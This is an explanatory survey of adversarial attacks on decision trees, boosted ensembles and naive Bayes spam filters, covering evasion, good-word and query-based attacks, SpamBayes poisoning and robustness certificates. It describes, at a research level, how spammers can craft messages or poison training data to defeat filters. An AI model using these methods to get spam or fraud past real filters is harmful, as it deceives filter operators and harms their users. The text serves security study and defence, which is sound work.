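# Evaluating adversarial attacks on decision trees, boosted trees and naive Bayes classifiers

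## Decision trees, naive Bayes and how classifiers are attacked

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. It might label an email as spam or legitimate, or a card payment as fraudulent or genuine. Developers train it on examples whose classes they already know. An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make a classifier err. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the input but not the trained classifier, for instance by rewording a spam message until the filter lets it through. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data, which damages the classifier trained on it.

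The first adversarial examples date to 2004 and targeted the linear classifiers in spam filters, according to a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by the US standards agency NIST (2025). In 2013 two research groups independently found that an attacker could produce such examples by following a model's gradient, and research then focused mostly on neural networks. Decision trees, which have no useful gradient, were studied less. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, remarked that such models had received very little attention. Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, reported that there were still almost no results for boosted trees.

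### Trees and tree ensembles

A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no tests. Each test compares one feature of the input with a fixed threshold, for example whether a payment exceeds 500 euros, and the result determines which test comes next. The path ends at a leaf, which holds a number. A tree with one test and two leaves is called a decision stump.

One tree is a weak predictor, so practitioners combine many into a tree ensemble. If $T_k(x)$ is the leaf value that tree $k$ gives for input $x$, the score of an ensemble of $K$ trees is

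$$f(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} T_k(x),$$

and the predicted class is positive when $f(x) > 0$ and negative otherwise. The two main kinds of ensemble differ in how the trees come about. In a random forest, the training program grows each tree separately on a random sample of the data, usually with a random choice of features at each split, and averages the results. An average fits the same formula: if the leaves hold probabilities and the cut-off is one half, subtracting one half from every leaf moves the cut-off to zero.

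Gradient boosting adds trees one at a time, fitting each to correct the errors of the ensemble so far. Andriushchenko and Hein describe this step for the exponential loss, a common loss function. Each training example gets the weight $\exp(-y f(x))$, where $y$ is the true class, $+1$ or $-1$, and $f(x)$ is the ensemble's current score. A misclassified example with a score of magnitude 1 has a weight of about 2.7, and a correctly classified one with a score of magnitude 2 has a weight of about 0.14, so mistakes have more influence on the next tree. The "gradient" in the name is the slope of the training loss with respect to the ensemble's score, not the slope with respect to the input, which an attacker would want.

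However the trees are built, their thresholds divide the input space into boxes. Every test has the same result throughout a box, so the score is piecewise constant, meaning that it stays the same inside each box and can jump at the border.

### Naive Bayes

A naive Bayes classifier starts from the frequency of each class and of each feature value within each class. The "naive" part is an assumption that features are independent of one another once the class is given. Under it, as Detavernier and De Bock (2026), in *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests*, set out, the joint probability of a class and an input is the class probability times one factor per feature. For two classes, dividing one product by the other and taking logarithms gives a sum:

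$$\log\frac{p(1 \mid x)}{p(0 \mid x)} = \log\frac{p(1)}{p(0)} + \sum_{i} \log\frac{p(x_i \mid 1)}{p(x_i \mid 0)}.$$

The left side is the log-odds of class 1, and the classifier predicts class 1 when it is positive. If a word occurs in 20% of spam and 2% of legitimate mail, its presence adds $\log 10$, or about 2.3, to the log-odds of spam, whatever else the message contains. An attacker who knows the frequencies can therefore rank every possible edit by its effect on the log-odds. This is rarely possible with trees, because the effect of changing one feature may depend on which branch the other features lead to.

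### Where these models remain in use

Banks are the best-documented users. In 2025 European banking supervisors held workshops with 13 banks that use AI for credit scoring or fraud detection. Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025), in *AI's impact on banking*, report that tree-based models were mainly used for both tasks, and neural networks mainly for fraud. The annex, the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), lists gradient boosting as a typical technique for fraud detection and reports that none of the banks used generative AI for either task. The supervisors warn against generalising from this small sample.

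The open-source email filters Rspamd and SpamAssassin both include Bayesian classifiers that learn from the user's own spam and legitimate mail. Both differ from textbook naive Bayes in combining the evidence with a chi-square method, and Rspamd also counts combinations of nearby words as well as single words. So the sum of log-odds is a simplified model of what they compute.

Trees no longer lead in accuracy on tabular data (data in rows and columns), as they did for years. *TabArena* (Erickson et al., 2025) compared 16 models on 51 tasks and found that the best neural networks, along with foundation models for small datasets, matched or beat boosted trees. A tabular foundation model is a large neural network pretrained on many tables, often synthetic ones. It takes a new dataset's labelled rows as context and predicts the remaining rows without further training. *TabFM* (Kong, Louidor Ilan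 et al., 2026) published rankings on the same 51 datasets in September 2026, and no standalone tree ensemble was among the top twelve methods for classification.

Those datasets suit foundation models, though, because they are small to medium-sized and their test rows are a random sample of the whole. In *Beyond IID*, Purucker and colleagues (2026) assembled 142 datasets that include harder cases. The foundation models they tried were competitive or better up to 100,000 rows, but did worse than trees and conventional neural networks on larger tables and on grouped data, where the test rows come from customers or hospitals absent from the training set. In *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), Prior Labs reports that its own newer foundation model ranks first overall on the same benchmark. Tuned conventional neural networks still outperform it on grouped data, on large tables and on data where the test rows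 come later in time. Stopping fraud as it happens is an example of the last, since the model must classify payments made after its training data ends. Foundation models have yet to win in these settings, but trees are not clearly the best choice there either. Attacks on trees are worth studying mostly because trees are already in use.

### How attacks on neural networks follow the gradient

A neural network's output changes gradually as its input changes. An attacker who knows the weights can compute the gradient of the loss, which lists how fast the network's error grows as each input feature rises. The simplest attack takes one step in the direction that list indicates. Goodfellow and colleagues (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, named it the fast gradient sign method:

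$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

Here $J$ is the loss, $\theta$ the network's weights, $y$ the true class and $\epsilon$ the perturbation budget, the largest change the attack may make to any feature. The attack moves every feature by exactly $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues explained the attack's success by the nearly linear behaviour of neural networks. In a linear model with 1,000 features and weights of average size 0.1, moving each feature by only 0.01 in the worst direction shifts the score by 1. One of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the inputs made this way, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

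Projected gradient descent repeats the step. Madry and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built a training method around it, and it became a standard test. In the form that Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, give, with $\alpha$ for the step size, one iteration is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big).$$

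$L$ is again the loss, and $\Pi$ moves the result back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it. Many small steps follow a curved loss better than one large step, so they make the attack stronger.

Both formulas need a nonzero gradient, but the gradient of a tree ensemble's score is zero almost everywhere. A small enough change to an input crosses no threshold, so the input reaches the same leaves and the score stays the same. The score jumps only at thresholds, where the gradient does not exist, and these take up no volume in the input space. Where the gradient is zero, its sign is also zero, so the attack returns the original input.

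Naive Bayes does not have this problem. When the features record whether each word is present, the log-odds are linear in those features, so the attacker can find the best edit directly. When the features are continuous and the model uses normal distributions for them, the score is smooth and gradient attacks work as usual.

### A worked example with two stumps

Consider an ensemble of two stumps. The first gives $-1$ if $x_1$ is below 0.50 and $+2$ otherwise. The second gives $-0.5$ if $x_2$ is below 0.3 and $+0.5$ otherwise. Together they divide the plane into four boxes, with these scores:

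| | $x_2$ below 0.3 | $x_2$ at least 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ below 0.50 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| $x_1$ at least 0.50 | +1.5 | +2.5 |

The input $(0.49, 0.2)$ lies in the top left box. Its score is $-1.5$, so the predicted class is negative, and the gradient there is $(0, 0)$. The fast gradient sign method therefore does not move the point at any budget, and neither does projected gradient descent started from the same point, however many steps it takes. But adding 0.01 to $x_1$ brings it to 0.50, which switches the first stump from $-1$ to $+2$ and raises the score to $+1.5$.

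Random guessing works better than following the gradient in this example. If an attacker may change each feature by up to 0.1 and picks a random point within that range, $x_1$ lands between 0.39 and 0.59 and reaches 0.50 or more 45% of the time. Random guessing is unlikely to work with hundreds of features, but an attacker who has the model can read the thresholds from the trees and try them. The difficulty with real ensembles is the number of combinations, which an exact search handles with an optimisation solver.

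### What the attacker can see

NIST sorts attackers by how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the model and its training data. Few real attackers know this much, and NIST says the main reason to assume it is to test the system against the worst case. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing but can usually submit inputs and observe the results. A gray-box attacker falls in between and may know, for example, which features a fraud model uses but not the trees it contains.

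Black-box attacks divide further by what the model returns for each query. A score-based attack uses the model's output scores, often to estimate a gradient from small changes to the input. In the stump example, increasing $x_1$ from 0.49 to 0.491 leaves the score at $-1.5$, so the estimated slope is zero, but increasing it by 0.01 changes the score by 3. Whether gradient estimation works on trees therefore depends heavily on the size of the change.

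A decision-based attack uses only the predicted labels, so the flat score does not hinder it. Suppose the attacker already has a positive point, $(0.8, 0.2)$, and repeatedly halves its distance to the original input, keeping the label positive. Four halvings bring $x_1$ down to about 0.509, less than 0.02 from its original value. According to NIST, recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

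An attacker who cannot query the target may still try a transfer attack, in which they build an adversarial input against a different model, the surrogate, and hope the input also fools the target.

Some attackers use simpler methods. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the system had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than run an optimiser. Cases like this show that white-box tests, which measure how badly a classifier could fail, are less useful for predicting which attacks criminals will take the trouble to carry out.

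### How far an input has to move

To compare attacks, an evaluator needs a measure of how much an attacker has changed an input. Kantchelian and colleagues use four distances, which other work on trees has also adopted. For a change $\delta = x' - x$:

- $L_0$ is the number of features that change, by however much.
- $L_1$ is the sum of the absolute changes, $\sum_i |\delta_i|$.
- $L_2$ is the ordinary straight-line distance, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$.
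- $L_\infty$ is the largest single change, $\max_i |\delta_i|$.

Moving the stump example from $(0.49, 0.2)$ to $(0.52, 0.24)$ changes the features by 0.03 and 0.04, which is a distance of 2 in $L_0$, 0.07 in $L_1$, 0.05 in $L_2$ and 0.04 in $L_\infty$. The choice of distance reflects a guess about which changes are hard for the attacker. $L_0$ suits a spammer who wants to add or remove as few words as possible, and Kantchelian and colleagues also allow a different weight for each feature. $L_\infty$ suits small errors or adjustments spread over all features. It is useless for yes-or-no features, because the distance is 1 whether one feature changes or all of them do.

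The measured size of a perturbation also depends on how the features are scaled. A change of 0.01 means one thing for a feature in thousands of euros and another for a count of bank accounts, so Andriushchenko and Hein first rescale every feature to run from 0 to 1. This does not solve the problem for trees because, as Kong and colleagues note, boosted trees are unaffected by any rescaling that preserves order. A bank could train on the logarithm of income instead of income and get essentially the same splits and predictions, but every distance along that feature would differ. A robustness figure for a tree ensemble therefore means little unless readers know how the features were scaled.

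Once the distance is fixed, the natural measure of robustness at an input is the minimal adversarial perturbation, the size of the smallest change that alters the prediction. With $c(x)$ for the predicted class,

$$r_p(x) = \min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad c(x+\delta) \neq c(x),$$

where $p$ stands for 0, 1, 2 or $\infty$. At $(0.49, 0.2)$ it is 0.01 in $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$, and 1 in $L_0$. Andriushchenko and Hein compare the prediction with the true class instead, so an input that the model already gets wrong has a minimum of zero. They also require the changed input to stay within a permitted set, which leaves room for feature constraints, the rules that an input must obey to describe something that could exist.

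### What attacks and proofs establish

Finding the exact minimum is often too slow, so evaluators use bounds instead. A successful attack gives an upper bound. The move to $(0.52, 0.24)$ flips the prediction at an $L_2$ distance of 0.05, so the minimum is at most 0.05. A certificate gives a lower bound by proving that no change within some budget alters the prediction. With a budget of 0.005, $x_1$ can reach at most 0.495 and $x_2$ at most 0.205. Neither crosses its threshold, so the score cannot change. The minimum therefore lies between 0.005 and 0.05, and a better attack or proof would narrow this range around the true value of 0.01.

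The same logic bounds robust accuracy over a whole test set, which is the share of inputs still classified correctly under attack within the budget. Suppose a model classifies all 100 test inputs correctly, an attack fools it on 30 of them, and certificates cover 55. Its robust accuracy is then between 55% and 70%. A better attack might succeed on some of the remaining 15 inputs, or a better proof might rule out every attack on them.

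A failed attack contributes nothing to either bound. On the stump example, projected gradient descent fails at every budget, and an evaluator who stopped there would report perfect robustness for a prediction that a change of 0.01 overturns. The same error has misled researchers working on neural networks. Andriushchenko and Hein warn that apparent robustness can come from gradient masking, where a defence hides the slope that the attack needs without removing the adversarial inputs, and that attacks which do not use gradients often break such defences. NIST describes a history of defences that passed weak tests and later fell to stronger attacks, with one study defeating 13 of them. NIST also lists a separate attack built to defeat several defences that relied on gradient masking. In an ordinary tree ensemble, the gradient is useless even without a defence.

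## Naive Bayes spam filters

A naive Bayes filter scores a message by its log-odds of being spam, which is a sum with one term per feature. An evaluator who knows the word frequencies can therefore compute the minimal adversarial perturbation exactly. If every change counts equally, this only requires sorting the possible changes by their effect on the score.

### Finding the smallest change by sorting

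Suppose a message scores 2.0 and the filter blocks everything that scores above zero. The spammer has four possible edits, which lower the score by 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. The two largest together lower it by 1.7, which is not enough. Adding the third brings the reduction to 2.3, so the message needs three edits. Other combinations don't need checking, because no set of $k$ edits can lower the score by more than the $k$ largest do. If a feature has more than two possible values, only the replacement that lowers the score most is considered.

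The result is the exact minimum in $L_0$, so an evaluator needs no separate certificate. Finding this minimum for tree ensembles requires an optimisation solver.

Sorting works because every edit costs the same. Suppose instead that the edits that lower the score by 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 cost 5, 4, 3 and 1 respectively. Taking the largest reductions first costs 12. Taking the largest reductions per unit of cost first is worse. The spammer makes the 0.3, 0.8 and 0.6 edits, which lower the score by only 1.7, and then has to add the 0.9 edit, for a total cost of 13. The lowest-cost solution is to make the 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 edits, which lower the score by exactly the required 2.0 and cost 10. This is a version of the knapsack problem, in which one chooses items with different weights and values to meet a limit, and no simple ordering solves every case.

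With more than two classes, the classifier has a separate log-odds for the current class against each other class. A program that classifies mail as spam, newsletters or personal messages has two log-odds for a message it labels spam, and one edit may lower them by different amounts. The attacker sorts the possible edits separately for each other class and keeps the shortest list, which gives the fewest edits that change the label to anything else. Forcing one particular label is harder, since that class must score higher than all the others.

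The sorted list gives the exact answer only if the attacker can also change each feature separately. This isn't possible in a filter that counts combinations of nearby words, as Rspamd does, because inserting one word changes several features at once.

### A game between spammer and filter

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated spam filtering as a game in which both sides have costs. In their experiments the filter gains 1 for every message it labels correctly and loses 1 for every spam message it lets through. Blocking a legitimate message costs it 10, 100 or 1,000, depending on the experiment. To maximise its expected gain, the filter should block a message only when

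$$\frac{P(\text{spam} \mid x)}{P(\text{legitimate} \mid x)} > \frac{1 + 10}{1 + 1} = 5.5.$$

With a penalty of 1,000 for labeling a legitimate message as spam, the filter labels a message as spam only if the odds that it is spam exceed 500.5 to 1. A higher penalty therefore means that a spammer has to change a message less to get it past the filter.

The spammer gains 20 for each spam message that arrives and pays for each edit. Their best strategy is to find the cheapest set of edits that brings the message down to the threshold and to make those edits if they cost less than the gain. Otherwise they send the message unchanged. Dalvi and colleagues write the search as an integer program and prove that it is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly. Their practical solution rounds the log-odds to whole numbers and fills in a table. If $M(i, w)$ is the lowest cost of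 reducing the score by $w$ using only the first $i$ features, then

$$M(i, w) = \min_{v} \big[ M(i-1,\; w - g_i(v)) + W_i(v) \big],$$

where $g_i(v)$ is the reduction from setting feature $i$ to the value $v$, and $W_i(v)$ is the cost of doing so. Leaving the feature alone is one of the options, with no reduction and no cost. The running time grows in proportion to the required reduction and the total number of feature values. In the slowest of their experiments the spammer's calculation took about half a second per email.

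The filter can respond by working out which messages a spammer would have disguised. Let $A(x)$ be the message that the spammer sends in place of $x$. The probability of seeing a message $x'$ among spam then becomes

$$P_A(x' \mid \text{spam}) = \sum_{x \neq x',\; A(x) = x'} P(x \mid \text{spam}) + I(x')\,P(x' \mid \text{spam}).$$

The sum is over the spam messages whose best disguise is $x'$. The indicator $I(x')$ is 1 if a spammer would send $x'$ unchanged and 0 if they would disguise it first. Suppose there are equal numbers of spam and legitimate messages and equal penalties for both errors. If $x'$ has probability 0.001 among legitimate mail and 0.0001 among untouched spam, the ordinary filter lets it through. If ten spam messages, each with probability 0.0003, have $x'$ as their best disguise, its probability among spam rises to 0.0031 and the adjusted filter blocks it.

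Conversely, if a message looks like spam but a spammer could easily have disguised it, $I(x')$ is 0 and the message is probably legitimate. Listing every message that a spammer might have changed into $x'$ can take exponential time, so Dalvi and colleagues bound the sum from below using messages that differ from $x'$ in a single feature. They report that this bound works well in practice.

They tested the game on two collections of email. Ling-Spam has 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. Email-Data has 642 legitimate messages about conferences and jobs and 789 spam messages. The spammer could add up to 20 words, add words totalling up to 200 characters, or replace up to 20 words with synonyms from the WordNet dictionary. On Ling-Spam, with a penalty of 10 for blocking legitimate mail, these numbers of spam messages got through out of 481:

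| Spammer's method | Ordinary naive Bayes | Adjusted filter |
|---|---|---|
| No changes | 94 | not reported |
| Adding words | 481 | 93 |
| Adding words, paying per character | 477 | 94 |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Adding twenty words was enough to get every spam message past the ordinary filter. The adjusted filter stopped about as much spam as the ordinary one had before the attack, except when the spammer used synonyms. It blocked at most one legitimate message per test, compared with two for the ordinary filter. The attack was probably easier than usual because the legitimate mail was about linguistics and contained many words that are rare in spam.

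The defence has a large advantage in this experiment because the filter knows the spammer's costs and method exactly, while the spammer assumes that the filter has not adapted. Dalvi and colleagues relaxed this slightly by running repeated rounds. In each round, the spammer trained a new naive Bayes model on the filter's latest decisions and attacked that model. The adjusted filter outperformed ordinary naive Bayes in every round, but when the spammer could only add words, the filter's performance kept alternating between two levels. Words that marked legitimate mail in one round filled the spam of the next, so they stopped helping and the spammer dropped them. Once they had disappeared from spam, they became useful again.

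### Good-word attacks

Real spammers do not have the filter's word probabilities. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek objected to the assumption that they do and measured what an attacker can do without them. The attacker adds "good words" to spam, meaning words that the filter associates with legitimate mail. In a passive attack, the spammer guesses which words are good. In an active attack, the spammer finds them by sending test messages to an account behind the filter and checking which ones the filter blocks.

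Two filters, one using naive Bayes and the other a maximum entropy model (another name for logistic regression), were trained on 500,000 messages labelled by Hotmail users and tested on 10,000 later messages to different users. Both add up one weight per feature, but maximum entropy training chooses the weights to separate spam from legitimate mail directly. With both filters set to block 10% of legitimate mail, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes.

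To compare attacks, Lowd and Meek estimated how many words a spammer would have to add to get half of the currently blocked spam through. Random dictionary words did not work. Many spammers were already padding their messages with random words, so on average these made a message look more like spam. Common English words helped, but it took between about 900 and 1,900 of them to defeat naive Bayes, depending on the source of the word list. The best passive method picked words that were frequent in ordinary English and rare in spam, which a spammer can find by counting words in public text. With Reuters news articles as the source of English, 112 words were enough against naive Bayes.

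The active attacks begin with one legitimate message and one spam message. The spammer changes the legitimate message into the spam one, a word at a time, until the filter labels it spam. This gives two nearly identical messages, one on each side of the filter's threshold. The spammer then adds dictionary words, one at a time, to the message that the filter barely blocks. Any word that gets the message through is a good word. This procedure, called the "first-N" attack, stops when it has found the required number of good words.

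The "best-N" attack then ranks the good words by weight. It adds a word typical of spam to the message and checks which good words still get the message through. Those good words have larger weights than the spam word. Repeating the test with other spam words narrows the list to the strongest good words.

| Attack | Words needed, naive Bayes | Test messages | Words needed, maximum entropy | Test messages |
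|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best passive attack | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| First-N | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Best-N | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

The maximum entropy filter was more accurate than naive Bayes and harder to beat by guessing, but much easier to beat with test messages, because some words had much larger negative weights. Adding words whose weights total −1 gets half the blocked spam through. The most negative weight in the naive Bayes filter was −0.13, so an attacker needed at least eight words to reach that total. In the maximum entropy filter it was −0.63. Guessing rarely finds a word with such a weight, but a systematic search does. When Lowd and Meek retrained the maximum entropy filter with a stronger penalty on large weights, each attack needed 60% to 100% more words, though the filter was still easier to beat than naive Bayes. An evaluation that used only passive attacks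 would have wrongly ranked the maximum entropy filter as more secure against an attacker with a test account.

Whether 62,000 test messages are worth sending depends on the size of the target. Lowd and Meek consider 100,000 reasonable for a spammer who wants to get 10 million messages through, but think even 10,000 may be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts.

Frequent retraining was the only defence that Lowd and Meek found effective. In their test, the spammer added words from a list of 1,000 until each message got through, and gave up after 100 words. When the spammer used Best-N words, naive Bayes blocked 87% less spam and the maximum entropy filter blocked more than 99% less. After retraining on 5,000 messages, with the spam among them modified in the same way, both filters blocked within about 1.4% of the original amount. This shows that a filter can unlearn a known list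 of words, but not how well the retrained filter would work against a spammer who then searches for new ones. Lowd and Meek say they hope filters can retrain faster than spammers can search.

### How many queries reveal a cheap change

A spammer can use the same list of good words in every message. A spammer may also want to get one particular message through with as few changes as possible, using only the filter's yes-or-no answers. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) asked how many queries this takes against a linear classifier, a model that compares a weighted sum of features with a threshold. Naive Bayes is a linear classifier when its features record whether each word is present.

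If the features are continuous and the attacker wants to minimize a weighted sum of the changes, they need to change only the feature whose classifier weight is largest relative to its weight in that sum. Changing any other feature would require a larger weighted change to lower the spam score by the same amount. To find this feature, the attacker starts near the classification threshold and changes each feature in turn until the label flips, which reveals the classifier's relative weights. The number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of features and the precision required.

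Yes-or-no features are harder to attack because the attacker cannot make small adjustments. Lowd and Meek prove that deciding whether a given feature can ever affect the label is NP-complete. The attacker can still find a message that gets past the filter with at most twice the minimum number of changes. The attacker starts with a legitimate message and lists all its differences from the spam they want to send. They undo any difference not needed to get past the filter, then look for two differences they can replace with a single new one. They repeat both steps until neither works.

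A small case shows why this ends within a factor of two. Suppose the attacker has made ten changes to a message, all necessary, and four different changes would also get it through. The best of those four must provide at least a quarter of the reduction needed. Any nine of the attacker's ten changes fall short of the full reduction, since otherwise the tenth would be unnecessary. Eight of those nine form four pairs, the weakest of which provides less than a quarter of the reduction. Replacing that pair with the best of the four changes therefore still gets the message through, so the attacker was not yet finished.

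The experiments used the same Hotmail data, with almost 290,000 features. The attacker could change only words they might plausibly guess, taken from either a dictionary of 23,000 words or a list of 1,000. Lowd and Meek ran the attack 1,000 times for each filter and word list and compared the results with the true minimum. They found that minimum by taking the most helpful weights first, as in the sorting argument.

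Against naive Bayes with the full dictionary, the median attack needed 23 changes and 261,000 queries. The median attack made 14% more changes than the minimum, and the worst made 50% more, well within the guarantee of 100%. With only the 1,000 most common words, the median attack needed 34 changes but about 25,000 queries, so a spammer could use 90% fewer queries by making 11 more changes. The maximum entropy filter was again easier to attack. With the full dictionary, the median attack on it needed 10 changes and 119,000 queries.

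These figures exclude runs in which the attack could not begin because swapping words in the message body did not change the label. This happened in 16% of runs against naive Bayes and 28% against maximum entropy, probably because other features, such as the headers, were decisive. Lowd and Meek expect that an attacker could usually avoid this by starting from a different pair of messages.

An attacker learns much more from each query if the filter shows its score. In *Classifier Evasion* (2010), Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues pointed out that an attacker can recover a linear score with $D$ features exactly from $D + 1$ queries by solving a system of linear equations. For the 23,000 dictionary words, that takes 23,001 queries, less than a tenth of the median number needed for one message when the attacker sees only labels. The attacker can then sort the weights for any message without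 further queries. Hiding the score therefore forces the attacker to make more queries, but Lowd and Meek's results show that it does not prevent the attack.

Later work extended the label-only guarantees to classifiers in which one of the two classes fills a convex region, one without dents or holes. Nelson and colleagues doubted that any efficient method exists for a class made of separate pieces, unless the method exploits the classifier's structure. The boxes that a tree ensemble assigns to one class are often separate.

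### Poisoning SpamBayes

Frequent retraining protects a filter from old good words, but it also lets attackers influence the training data. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed how to use this against SpamBayes, an open-source filter with more than 700,000 downloads at the time. The attacker sends messages that the filter correctly learns as spam but fills them with words from legitimate mail. After retraining, the filter treats those words as signs of spam and blocks legitimate messages. If it blocks enough of them, the user turns the filter off and receives all the spam.

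SpamBayes gives each word $w$ the score

$$P_S(w) = \frac{N_S(w)/N_S}{N_S(w)/N_S + N_H(w)/N_H},$$

where $N_S$ and $N_H$ are the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in training, and $N_S(w)$ and $N_H(w)$ are the numbers of each that contain the word. It pulls the scores of rare words towards a default value and combines the most telling scores with a chi-square test, much as Rspamd and SpamAssassin do. The resulting message score runs from 0 to 1. By default SpamBayes labels messages up to 0.15 legitimate and those above 0.9 spam, and marks the rest as unsure. The word scores still rest on the naive Bayes assumption of independence.

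That independence makes the best attack easy to find. Adding a word to an attack message does not affect the score of any other word, and raising a word's score never lowers the score of a message that contains it. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail should therefore include every word they can. In a training set of 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, a word that occurs in 50 of the legitimate messages and no spam has a score of 0. After the filter trains on 101 attack messages containing the word, its score rises to about 0.66, before the adjustment for rare words.

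Nelson and colleagues tested this "dictionary attack" on a public collection of 92,189 emails, with most of the legitimate ones coming from Enron. They trained the filter on 10,000 messages, half of them spam. One attack used an English dictionary of 98,568 words, and another used the 90,000 most common words in Usenet discussion groups. The Usenet list worked better because it included slang and common misspellings. With 101 attack messages, 1% of the training set, the Usenet attack caused the filter to misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The attack messages were very long, so a limit on message length would make the attack much less effective. At 2% of the training set, they contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail together.

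A focused attack needs less text because it aims to block one expected message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker includes the words they think the message will contain. In a test with only 20 targets, 300 attack messages against an inbox of 5,000 changed the label of 12 targets (60%) when the attacker guessed 30% of each target's words correctly.

Nelson and colleagues tried two defences. One measures how much each new message would harm the filter before accepting it for training, by training small filters with and without the message and comparing how many legitimate messages each classifies correctly. In a test with 120 ordinary spam messages and seven variants of the dictionary attack, it caught every attack message and rejected no ordinary spam. It failed against focused attacks because these target a message that has not arrived yet and have little effect on how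 the filter classifies existing mail.

The other defence resets the thresholds after each round of training. It kept legitimate mail out of the spam folder, but the filter marked almost all spam as unsure, even when attack messages made up only 1% of the training set. Counting only blocked legitimate messages would have made this defence look successful.

### When missing training data can change a prediction

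These experiments measure the damage from particular attacks. A certificate against poisoning must cover every change to the training data within some limit, and naive Bayes is simple enough to allow this for one kind of change. In *Naive Bayes Classifiers over Missing Data*, Bian, Ouyang and colleagues (2024) determine whether any way of filling in a table's missing feature values could change a given prediction.

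The number of ways to fill the gaps grows exponentially, but only two extremes matter for each class. Let $N_l$ be the number of training rows with class $l$, out of $n$ in total. Let $E_{l,j}$ be the number of those whose value for feature $j$ matches the input, and $M_{l,j}$ the number in which that value is missing. The support for class $l$, which is the product that naive Bayes compares between classes, lies between

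$$S^{\downarrow}_l = \frac{N_l}{n}\prod_j \frac{E_{l,j}}{N_l} \quad\text{and}\quad S^{\uparrow}_l = \frac{N_l}{n}\prod_j \frac{E_{l,j} + M_{l,j}}{N_l}.$$

The lowest support for a class assumes that no missing entry matches the input, and the highest assumes that all of them do. The prediction is certain exactly when the lowest support for one class exceeds the highest support for every other. Both extremes can occur together because each row has a known class, and filling in the rows of one class does not affect the counts for another. In a small example from Bian and colleagues, with nine rows and two features, the lowest support for the predicted class is 1/6 and the highest for the other class is 1/15, so no way of filling in the missing entries changes the prediction.

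Checking whether missing values could change a prediction takes about as long as training the classifier. On ten datasets with 20% to 80% of values missing, an index of the counts made checking 16 inputs 10 to 20 times faster than repeating an earlier method for each one. Sampling 100 random completions was even slower, and it can misclassify a prediction as safe if the sample misses the completions that change it.

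An attacker could use the same counts to poison a complete table by altering as few entries as possible. To weaken the current class, the attacker removes matches from the feature with the fewest matching rows in that class. To strengthen a rival class, they add matches to the feature with the fewest matches in that class. Bian and colleagues prove that, for each rival, the attacker can reach the minimum number of changes by using only one of these two methods throughout. The attacker therefore calculates how many changes each method needs for every rival, much as in the sorting argument for evasion.

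In another nine-row example, the predicted class has a support of 1/6 and its rival 2/45. Two rows of the predicted class match the input on its rarest feature. Changing one of them lowers the support to 1/12, which is still higher than the rival's. Changing both lowers it to zero, and the prediction flips. This example uses raw frequencies. Most practical filters smooth their counts so that no probability reaches zero, and flipping their predictions would generally take a different number of changes.

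For a single input, the minimum number of altered entries needed to change the prediction is also a certificate, since altering fewer entries cannot change it. For several inputs at once, finding the minimum is NP-complete when there are three or more features. The certificate covers only changes to existing feature values, so it does not apply to the attack on SpamBayes, which adds new rows.

### Changes to the learned probabilities

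The word "robustness" has another meaning in work on naive Bayes. In their 2026 paper, Detavernier and De Bock change the probabilities that the classifier has learned, rather than the input or the training data. The robustness value of a prediction is the size of the smallest such change that could produce a different class. They want to know which predictions to trust when the learned probabilities may be wrong, for example because there was little training data. *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) explains that the value measures how much uncertainty there could be without changing the prediction, regardless of how much there is.

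One way to define the size of a change is to mix each learned distribution with an arbitrary one, giving the arbitrary one a weight of $\delta$. A learned probability $q$ can then fall to $(1-\delta)q$ or rise to $(1-\delta)q + \delta$. The worst case lowers every probability that supports the predicted class $\hat c$ and raises every one that supports a rival $c$. With $N$ features, the prediction is robust at size $\delta$ if, for every rival,

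$$(1-\delta)^{N+1}\, p(\hat c)\prod_{i} p(x_i \mid \hat c) > \big[(1-\delta)p(c)+\delta\big]\prod_{i}\big[(1-\delta)p(x_i \mid c)+\delta\big].$$

As $\delta$ grows, the left side shrinks and the right side generally rises. The robustness value is the $\delta$ at which the condition first fails. Detavernier and De Bock also derive versions for two other measures of distance between distributions, total variation and chi-squared divergence.

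Detavernier and De Bock tested the values on 11 small datasets, including two on credit, by rejecting the least robust predictions and measuring accuracy on the rest. With the chi-squared version, naive Bayes had an average accuracy of 82.2% when 10% of predictions were rejected and 93.1% when 90% were rejected. The best of six standard uncertainty measures reached 82.5% and 92.5% at the same rejection rates. The differences are small, and they do not say which method is best. Their method has a practical advantage over three of the six measures, which require training the classifier several more times.

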